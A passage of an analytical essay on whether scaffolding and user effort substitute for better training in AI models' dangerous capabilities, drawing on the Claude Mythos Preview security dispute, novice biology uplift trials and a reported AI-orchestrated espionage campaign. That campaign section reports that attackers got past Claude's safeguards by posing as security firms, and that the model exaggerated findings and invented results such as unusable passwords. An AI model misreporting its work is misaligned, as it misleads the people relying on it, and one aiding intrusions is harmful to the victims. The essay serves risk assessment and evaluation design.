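Training is still necessary in Ord's account, because the base model could not have made good use of the longer reasoning. His division of the gain between training and longer reasoning rests on a few published charts, mostly from OpenAI. The cost per use may also fall. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, a use that costs 30 times as much today would fall to the lower price in about eighteen months.

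### Possible in principle, or affordable

If "the capability was already there" means only that some number of attempts would have produced a success, it is true of almost anything. Yue and colleagues point out that even words chosen at random would eventually spell out a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. They therefore base their argument on successes within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which people can actually run.

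The other meaning is that a particular user could have afforded it. Assessing this claim requires a success rate, a price per attempt and a way to check the results. At $2 per run, the 50-step task with a 1 in 70,000 chance of success costs about $140,000 per success, even if checking is free. An intelligence agency could pay that, but a teenager couldn't. If prices fell tenfold each year, the cost would drop to $1,400 in two years, without any change to the model.

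A finding that a model lacked a capability needs the same details. If a model has a 0.5% chance of success on each independent attempt, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts will see no successes about 61% of the time. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts with the same model has a more than 99% chance of at least one success.

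## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview and smaller models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before similarly capable models became widely available. Within two days, the security company AISLE replied that small, cheap models could already do much of the same work inside a well-designed system. Other security companies and researchers ran their own tests, often on the same flaws. The dispute is the closest we have to a direct test of whether expert effort with weaker models can replace better training on a dangerous task.

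### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. According to the paper, Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically to do this, and the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that's right, a developer can't avoid the skill by leaving hacking out of the training, and other companies' models should acquire it as they get better at programming. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation, because only Anthropic knows what went into the training.

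Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. People who say better model training removes the need for expertise have cases like this in mind. But this is only an anecdote, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried, how many failed, or whether any of them had tried the same thing with an older model. Engineers at an AI company also know far more about software than someone who cannot program.

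Anthropic's comparisons with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, are better evidence. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. In another test, each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and the researchers graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the two lowest levels roughly 250 to 275 times, and Mythos Preview reached them 595 times. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

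So training roughly doubled the number of minor crashes and made a much larger difference to serious attacks. Neither experiment shows what an expert could have achieved with Opus 4.6 in two weeks.

### AISLE's reply

Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, tested eight small or inexpensive models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells its own system for finding and fixing flaws, so AISLE benefits if customers believe that the model matters less than the system. (Anthropic, of course, benefits if they believe the opposite.)

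Fort cut out the function that contained each flaw, added some context, and asked each model to assess it once, without tools. All eight models detected the flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The second flaw, in the related system OpenBSD, was much subtler. Only GPT-OSS-120B fully explained it, and Kimi K2 partly explained it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, described the flawed OpenBSD code as robust.

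Fort called this pattern jagged because the models' ranking changed from task to task and didn't follow their size or price. He concluded that a company's lasting advantage comes from its system and the security expertise built into it.

He acknowledged that the models had received the right function, often with hints, so their scores were an upper bound on what they would achieve in an unaided search. He hadn't given them tools or let them run code. He also said the experiments didn't show that open models could find a flaw and turn it into an exploit from start to finish, and he expected that Mythos Preview was very capable.

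Fort also complained that Anthropic had presented several different jobs as one. An attacker who starts with nothing has to find where to look, spot the flaw, check that it is real and build an exploit. Whether expert effort can replace training depends heavily on the job.

### Finding where to look

Fort's first test skipped this step, since he had already picked out the function. Mythos Preview had help with it too. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, then ran separate copies of the model on different files, starting with the highest rated. On OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced the showcased flaw along with several dozen other findings. The scaffold was simple, and Carlini and colleagues published a description that a competent programmer could follow.

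In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to find flaws without first judging where to look. He wrote a scanner of about 1,700 lines that sends every file to a cheap model. For each file, it requests a briefing, then a search for flaws, then several reviews of any flaws found. In ten hours it scanned about 35,000 files from the kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system, and hundreds of suspected flaws survived review. AISLE examined the strongest 30 to 40 more closely and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years.

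All this, with a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost under $100 in model fees. A cheap model can read all the code, but someone then has to check what it reports, and the fees don't include that work. If an expert at $100 an hour spent an hour on each of the 30 to 40 candidates, the checking would cost $3,000 to $4,000.

AISLE has put the scanner online, so other people can now search this way without designing anything. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent researcher ran it on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the showcased flaw, using two open-weight models. Both missed the flaw at first. One model had wrongly concluded that the code was safe, but it found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of that file. The other had found the flaw and then discarded it during review, but it kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeat reviews. The project cost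 about $12. Since a few repeated attempts reversed the result, any experiment in this dispute that ran a model only once or a few times could be misleading.

AISLE's best evidence on searching for flaws is its record on real software. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* compares public credits for newly discovered flaws. AISLE and Anthropic had three each in FreeBSD. In the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, AISLE had five credits and Anthropic had one, for a flaw AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Maintainers confirmed all of these flaws, so the discoveries can't be attributed to hints in a prompt.

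The tally doesn't show that the two systems are equally good, however. Anthropic said in April that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it couldn't publish them. Nobody outside the company knows how hard it had searched OpenSSL. AISLE's results also took a few dozen people and about a year of work. They show that a specialist company can make up for weaker training at this step, but not that any user can.

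The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a similar experience, which the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes in his blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug. In the previous eight to ten months, AISLE's system and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes, including fixes for perhaps a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg called the hype around Mythos Preview "primarily marketing".

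He added that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos Preview might do better on other software. A scan of code that other AI tools have just cleaned is weak evidence of how the tools would compare on code that nobody has scanned. But curl still had flaws after the scan. Later in May, when people were sending in more than one security report a day, many prepared with AI, Stenberg had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication.

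Some Glasswing partners reported large numbers of new flaws, but funding may partly explain this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of high-severity and critical flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for its models, however, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Epoch AI therefore considered it unclear how much Mythos Preview had improved the search for flaws.

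### Spotting the flaw

Fort's result of eight out of eight depended on how much code the models had to read. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, gave five models the whole file containing each showcased flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Each of the five models had eight runs per flaw. They included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both much stronger than most of the models Fort tested.

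None of the 40 runs on the OpenBSD file was fully correct, and only one named the right function as its main finding. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function first in two of its eight runs. Opus 4.6 named it in seven, but only after reporting something else. When Semgrep supplied only the function, the three leading commercial models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every run. The OpenBSD flaw was still hard, and Opus 4.6 explained it fully in one of eight runs.

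Eight runs can't rule out a low success rate, but the results show that Fort's first experiment tested an easier task than the one Mythos Preview had done.

A scaffold can make up much of the difference, at least for the FreeBSD flaw. Fort's scanner, running on the same whole file with six models, detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs, and even GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest, succeeded in two of three. This is probably the dispute's clearest case of a scaffold doing what a stronger model could not do unaided.

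This case also favours the scanner, because Fort wrote it after Anthropic had published the flaw and tuned its prompts to the broad class of mistakes that the flaw belongs to. He doesn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw with the scanner. When he tried it on flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, it reliably detected only a handful.

AISLE's later and larger study, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that AISLE's system had found in eight real projects. The models received the relevant files but no description of the flaws, and each scanned every case four times. The best model found 65 of the 95, and all ten together found 85. A single scan by each of the four best models would find about 68, slightly more than four scans by the best one. Adding a written briefing on the code or extra rounds of review to the scaffold made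 little difference to how many flaws the models found. Most of the gain therefore came from repeating scans and using different models, which costs money but takes almost no skill.

With the briefing, a typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code, which runs on many websites, but only 31% of those in C, the programming language of most operating systems. Nine of the 11 flaws that no model found were in C. Simecek and colleagues did not test Mythos Preview or any other leading model, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining flaws a better-trained model would have found. The method also probably looks better on their sample than it would on others, because AISLE's system had already found every flaw in the sample.

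A scaffold and a few repeated scans have largely substituted for better training in finding common kinds of flaws. They have worked much less well on subtle flaws, and an attacker may need only one of those.

### Checking the finding

A model that flags all code as flawed will catch every flaw, so catching flaws doesn't show that it can tell flawed code from fixed code. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a test of this ability that a reader had suggested. Fort ran six models three times each on both the original FreeBSD function and the fixed version. They flagged the original in all 18 runs, but also flagged the fixed version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right every time.

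If a model raised false alarms at that rate on ordinary code, scanning 1,000 functions with one flaw among them would produce more than 600 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is presumably lower, because fixed code looks unusually similar to flawed code. But an expert would still have many alarms to check, and a beginner wouldn't know which to check first.

Fort replied that a good system filters these errors out, and his scanner provides some support. Three of the models took part in both experiments, and these are their correct answers on the FreeBSD flaw:

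| Model | Flawed code, function alone | Flawed code, whole file in scanner | Fixed code, function alone | Fixed code, whole file in scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20B went from always raising a false alarm to never raising one, and it still usually found the flaw. But the scores count only alarms about this one flaw. When clearbluejar first ran the scanner on 50 files, it reported 30 findings as valid, and only one was a real defect. The researcher then added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This stage cut the 30 findings to five, and it kept the showcased flaw in all five tests that included it. Building the stage required knowing what makes a flaw reachable. The code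 is now public, so others can use the filter without that knowledge, though a person still has to check the five remaining findings.

Some flaws take much less judgement to confirm. Many of the most serious ones corrupt a program's memory, which a standard tool can detect automatically while the program runs. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. Because an automatic check was available, the older model didn't need better training for its reports to be trustworthy.

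Mythos Preview seems better at checking its own findings, partly because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic had collected 23,019 suspected flaws by late May. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% of those to be real. Carlini and colleagues had described sorting the findings and then sending the most severe to reviewers first, so the figure for the unsorted output could be quite different.

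Companies that used the model still wanted experts to work with it. Tenable, which sells security software, reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the number and severity of findings varied by as much as 30% between runs, and that raw output was expensive to validate. At this step, experts can make up for a good deal of model training, but better-trained models still need them.

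### Building the exploit

AISLE's evidence is weakest on exploitation. In his first post, Fort asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible plans, but none found Mythos Preview's way around one practical obstacle. Several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test. He thought Mythos Preview might have a real advantage in this creative step, and in the later post he said that AISLE did not claim to match it at writing exploits.

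Independent researchers Lee and Brumley (2026) measured the difference in *ExploitBench*. They gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, with the browser's usual defences switched on. For each flaw, the model saw the fix and had up to 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one use of a tool. An automatic grader recorded how far the model got, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice.

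The experiment varied the model and the scaffold separately, so it is especially useful for comparing the effects of training and scaffolding. In a plain scaffold, Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 18 of the 41 flaws, while none of the eight publicly available models reached it on any. GPT-5.5 reached it on one when run in OpenAI's own coding product instead. The better scaffold therefore added one success, or two by the project's later public scoreboard, compared with 18 from better training.

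Lee and Brumley also tried coaching the models as they worked. This helped some models and hurt others, and they concluded that a lack of coaching was not what held the models back. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 flaws when they combined the attempts with and without coaching. The combined figure includes twice as many attempts, so the extra three successes may not be due to coaching.

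Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic describe a second academic test, ExploitGym, which gives models two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. Running in Claude Code, Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The organisers had switched off some defences, which makes the test easier than a real attack. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, but ExploitBench's creators verified the results.

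None of these experiments gave an older model the best help an expert could provide. The help consisted of a coding product and some automatic coaching, rather than two weeks of work by a professional exploit writer. People can also build such exploits without any AI, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working one for each V8 flaw of this kind. In the cost model, C₀ is therefore finite here, but at least the price of a rare specialist. Nobody in the dispute measured how much an older model would reduce that specialist's work.

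Repeated attempts might replace some of the training, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. If Opus 4.6's two successes on Firefox came from 400 attempts, each attempt had a 0.5% chance on average, and 600 more would give

1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

That is far too optimistic if both successes came from one unusually easy flaw.

The gap was narrower on websites. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. Its benchmark counts a success only when the system finds a flaw and shows a way to act on it. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both could read the website's source code. It was less impressive at validating exploits than at reading code, and losing access to the live website reduced its performance more than losing the source code did. XBOW's product supplies access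 to the live website, so the company had an interest in that finding.

When Ziegler compared the models at equal cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best choice on XBOW's benchmarks. Anthropic had said it would charge five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for an Opus model, and running GPT-5.5 for longer often gave better results for the same money. For these attacks, a user who already had XBOW's tools and a moderate budget could make up for a model's weaker training by running it for longer.

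AISLE also understates how much building exploits matters to attackers. Fort points out that defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, and that each fix removes something an attacker could have used. But an attacker can skip discovery by taking a flaw that has just become public and attacking people who haven't installed the update. ExploitBench reproduces this situation. Cheap models that find flaws give this attacker little, because the flaw is already known, but a model that turns the published fix into an exploit could save them most of the work.

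### Whether other models have caught up

Some of the disagreement came from comparing different versions of the same model. Epoch AI notes that early evaluations used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, but Glasswing's partners received a considerably stronger version in April. Scores on several of the older tests were also too close to the maximum to distinguish the two versions.

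Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, into a single index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On the central estimate, a model exactly on trend would match Mythos Preview around November 2026. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within six to twelve months. On either estimate, better training gave Anthropic's partners a head start of only months.

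Anthropic's next generally available models still trailed Mythos Preview. In June, Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of a set of simulated attacks from start to finish, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

Open-weight models have come closest at finding flaws. In the *HoF-Bench* test, DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62 of the 95 flaws, three fewer than the best of the small commercial models. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covered one class of website flaw, in which a user can reach other people's data. Mythos Preview came 15th of 17 setups by the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model that cost $4.29 per run beat it on both that measure and accuracy. The comparison was uneven because Semgrep scored Mythos Preview by a different method and Anthropic's product was looking for many other kinds of flaw at the same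 time.

No open-weight model had a result comparable to Mythos Preview's for building exploits in these tests. Such a result would matter because Anthropic can restrict only its own model. An open-weight model that could do what Mythos Preview did on ExploitBench would give the same ability to anyone able to run it, and AISLE's scanner is already available to download.

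## How much effort real users and attackers supply

Someone who downloads AISLE's scanner still has to install it, pay for the model and sort through its findings. If most attackers would do that work anyway, better training adds few attackers. Researchers have watched novices use AI in controlled trials and worked out what a skilled attacker could add for a few dollars. Anthropic has described how an organised group used its model in a real campaign. None of this evidence measures N(c), the number of people with harmful intent who can spend at least c, but it suggests which kinds of effort are scarce.

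### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and paid them to work alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in summer 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

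The tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks after seeing the results, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or a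 large help.

There were clearer signs that AI helped with partial progress. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner at growing cells, the easiest of the central tasks. AI seems to have helped beginners start and get further, without helping many more of them finish.

Five of the beginners without AI, about one in 15, completed the central tasks with 156 hours and a search engine, so C₀ was within reach of some beginners, at least for this simplified version of the work. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they set the stages as separate tasks. A real attacker would have to find the laboratory and materials and join the stages together.

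### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices far more when the whole task was on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices questions and programming problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models. Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

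The paper describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. The effect is large by either measure and unlikely to be chance. On a set of hard virology questions, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

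Ten people answered most of the written questions. The participants were beginners at biology, but some had experience in testing models or writing prompts. A person with no experience in either biology or AI might do worse.

The models didn't help on one long virology problem, where the AI group scored 53% and the other group 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. If their explanation is right, the result is a small example of how uplift depends on the alternative, since the same model adds less for someone who already has the right document.

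The two studies used models from roughly the same period, so the models' age doesn't explain why only one found a large effect. A novice at a computer can often hand in what the model wrote. In a laboratory, the novice must also recognise a healthy cell culture and keep it free of contamination. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Writing an exploit is much more like the computer tasks, and the attacker can also run the exploit to see whether it works, which the novices could rarely do with their answers.

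### Performance that users fail to draw out

The novices in the computer study often scored lower than the models they were using, and in those cases would have done better by copying the model's answers. On a molecular biology test, people with AI scored 25% and a model alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, people with AI scored 42% and a model alone scored 61%.

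Most participants tried to check the models' answers. Checking is normally sensible, but a novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may throw out the right one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Human judgement did help on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where people with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found some of those questions online, which may have helped them.

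In the laboratory trial, too, many people didn't use some of the models' abilities. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a photograph to a model, even though much of the work was visual. But heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may take more skill than the participants had or could pick up in four hours of training.

The models caused part of the problem. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Those may have been what METR calls real failures, which a small change to the prompt wouldn't have fixed. The trial can't distinguish them from failures by the user, because nobody gave skilled users the same models and tasks.

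For novices, "users could have done this with the old model" is weak reassurance. These participants had plenty of time and free access to the best models of the day, and many still couldn't draw out what the models could do. Beginners don't readily become skilled just by spending time, at least over eight weeks, so estimating C₀ in hours will make a capability look more accessible to them than it is.

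The same evidence makes a model's test score a weaker guide to how dangerous the model is when a novice uses it. A new model might score ten points higher when tested alone and still be no more useful to someone who can't use the extra ability. That person benefits only if the model also needs less guidance, for example because it does the whole task itself. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly did this for engineers without security training who obtained exploits from it. Further training by the developer or a better product could therefore give novices access to ability that models already have but novices fail to draw out today.

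Volunteers are also an imperfect stand-in for attackers. The laboratory participants were paid by the hour, and presumably nobody in either study wanted to cause harm. Someone with a grievance might work for years or find an accomplice. And if thousands of people try, the danger comes from the most able few, and the average of 77 volunteers is very weak evidence of what those few could do.

### A skilled attacker with $36

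Someone who already knows how to build an agent can improve it very cheaply. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied what such an attacker could do with an open-weight model, a small amount of computing and no outside help. They considered five kinds of improvement:

- more attempts at the same task, as measured by pass@k
- more rounds of action within each attempt
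- prompts that the model revises after a failure
- further training of the model on its own successes
- changes that the model makes to its own scaffold.

They tested these on 36 puzzles from a security competition for high-school students. In each one, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, so it's obvious when it has succeeded. The unimproved agent had an average success rate of 0.58 in a single attempt. With a budget of eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, the researchers raised this by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to at least

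0.58 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81.

That is about eight more puzzles out of 36, for less than $36. Revising the prompt after each failure worked best, ahead of simply trying again.

The improved figure is based on several attempts at each puzzle and the baseline on one, so the improved figure overstates what an attacker could do against a live system that locks accounts after a few failures. Wei and colleagues assess such systems separately. With a small budget, they found the largest gains where the agent could start over.

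The $36 covers only computing, not the researchers' time and knowledge, which would have cost far more. Wei and colleagues argue that the methods could still help less sophisticated attackers, because the model improves itself without expert advice. This is plausible now that they have written the software and put it online. But a person still has to get it running on a rented chip and choose a suitable target, and puzzles for teenagers are much easier than breaking into a defended network.

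People with the right skills could already score 0.81 on such puzzles for the price of a meal, so if a developer released a model that reached that score in one attempt, it would add few attackers from this group. The same release might matter a great deal to people like the laboratory volunteers.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Some attackers put in engineering effort. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

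The group had built a framework around Claude that split each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of the model, tracked progress and combined the results. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. Nearly all the hacking tools were standard open-source ones, so the group's engineering went mostly into connecting them to the model.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

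If Claude's work replaced human work one for one, the same staff could have run between five and ten times as many attacks. The real multiplier was probably lower, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. The estimate also leaves out the work of building the framework, which a less organised group would find hardest to supply. Anthropic gives no figure for how long that took.

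According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, experts thought Anthropic's report had probably exaggerated the model's independence and played down the human role, and some suspected it was marketing. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* says independent security researchers questioned whether the automation was unprecedented. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's estimate, since only the company can see how the group used Claude.

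Whether Anthropic or the sceptics are right about the percentages, a well-resourced group was willing to build a scaffold, correct the model's mistakes and keep people on hand to supervise it. If the sceptics are right, the attackers did more of the work themselves than Anthropic thinks. This is some evidence that if organised attackers could have got a result from an older model with effort, they would have made the effort.

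The group chose Claude, a leading commercial model, even though Anthropic could monitor its accounts and close them, and did. It could have run an open-weight model on its own machines, where Anthropic couldn't monitor it. The group may have chosen Claude only for convenience, but the choice fits the argument that a scaffold is more useful with a better model inside it. The case therefore isn't evidence that such groups are indifferent to how a model was trained.

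Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups can now potentially mount attacks on this scale, because the tools were so ordinary. The case doesn't fully support this, since the attack also relied on a custom-built framework operated by professionals. Teiss' *Claude attacks expose rise of autonomous hacking* separately reports that researchers at OALABS found a relatively low-skilled attacker using Claude and OpenAI's Codex to survey targets, analyse stolen data and write code. This attacker had ready-made coding products and didn't need to design a framework. One case doesn't show how many people tried the same thing and failed, though.

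Known cases are a biased sample, since they include only attackers who were caught, often because a company could inspect its own logs. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately and puts in a lot of effort is the least likely to appear in a report like Anthropic's.

### Measuring uplift in people

Testing a model alone can miss what people do with it, so some researchers want developers to study people using it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for trials with at least three conditions: people working without AI, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Comparing people with and without the model shows what the model adds, and comparing people using the model with the model alone shows whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on its answers.

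Their main measure is the uplift ratio,

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI).

For the main outcome of the laboratory trial, U was 5.2 / 6.6 ≈ 0.8. For the computer study it was about 3.4. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. With small groups the warning could easily be false. If 2% of novices could do a task unaided, a control group of 76 would contain no successes about

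0.98⁷⁶ ≈ 22%

of the time.

The first objection to such trials is that they are too small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind and discussed 16 studies with them. The median study had 110 participants. Whether that is enough depends on the effect that would worry us. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, and give a fivefold increase as an example. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, each group then needs roughly

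n ≈ 13 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, using the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Starting from the 6.6% in the laboratory trial, that gives:

| Increase in the success rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 times (to 33%) | about 50 |
| 2 times (to 13%) | about 530 |
| 1.4 times (to 9%) | about 2,700 |

The laboratory trial was large enough to detect a fivefold increase in the number of capable novices, and its result is good evidence that models of that date did not cause one. It was far too small to detect a doubling, which would be serious for most dangers. Detecting a doubling would take more than 1,000 people and, at 156 hours each, about 164,000 hours of their time. Few organisations will pay for a trial that large.

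Trials also take months, while new models arrive every few weeks. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running, and the researchers gave it to the AI group partway through. Paskov and colleagues found that practitioners worried about this and about related problems, such as users becoming more skilled and changes in the ordinary alternative to a new model.

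That alternative is getting harder to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting on chemical and biological tests, points out that search engines now build AI into their results and that control participants may use AI at home. In the laboratory trial, four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, but people who work without AI will become harder to find, and comparisons with them will become less representative of ordinary life.

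Comparing AI with no AI also can't show whether better training adds danger, which is the question in this dispute. A trial to test that would give one group the old model, another the old model with a published scaffold, and a third the new model. Neither of the two biology studies did this. The differences would probably be smaller than those between AI and no AI, so the trial would need more people. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 10% to 14% would take about 1,700 people in each group.

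One response is to stop seeking statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (a 2025 pilot study) argues that a good trial should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, since regulators don't currently use such studies to make yes-or-no decisions. The step-by-step records in the laboratory trial support this, as they were more informative than the nine successes. But a developer can't estimate how many more people will succeed from a description of how a dozen volunteers worked, and a company could select only the details that looked reassuring.

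Vaccaro and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat a full trial for every model. They propose using past trials to learn how uplift rises with scores on ordinary tests, then predicting it for new models and saving new trials for the worrying cases. The laboratory trial shows how hard that prediction may be. Models were already doing very well on written biology tests, and surveyed experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were well off, the second about five times too high. Any formula would also have to be based on several trials, and three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

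Still, a trial can be useful after its models are out of date. Later models will mostly be more capable and users more practised, so the uplift a sound trial found last year is a reasonable minimum for this year, provided the safeguards haven't become stricter. A finding of little or no uplift goes out of date much sooner. The computer study can therefore still support the claim that models help novices with written biology, but the laboratory trial can't show that today's models give them no help with lab work.

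## How assessments and laws should count user effort

Developers rarely have time to run a human trial before they release a model, so they base most release decisions on tests of the model itself. Whoever runs such a test has to choose the scaffold, the prompts and the number of attempts, and so assumes some amount of user effort. These choices can determine whether the model counts as dangerous.

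### Three designs for a test

In worst-case testing, evaluators try to match the most determined attacker they worry about. They build the best scaffold they can, fine-tune the model if attackers could do the same, allow many attempts, and add a safety margin for later improvements. Supporters can accept that most users will never get the same result and still favor this approach, because someone may publish an expert's scaffold, as AISLE did with its scanner, and for some harms a single success is too many. Underestimating a model is also worse than overestimating it, since the first may lead to a release that nobody can undo and the second may delay a product.

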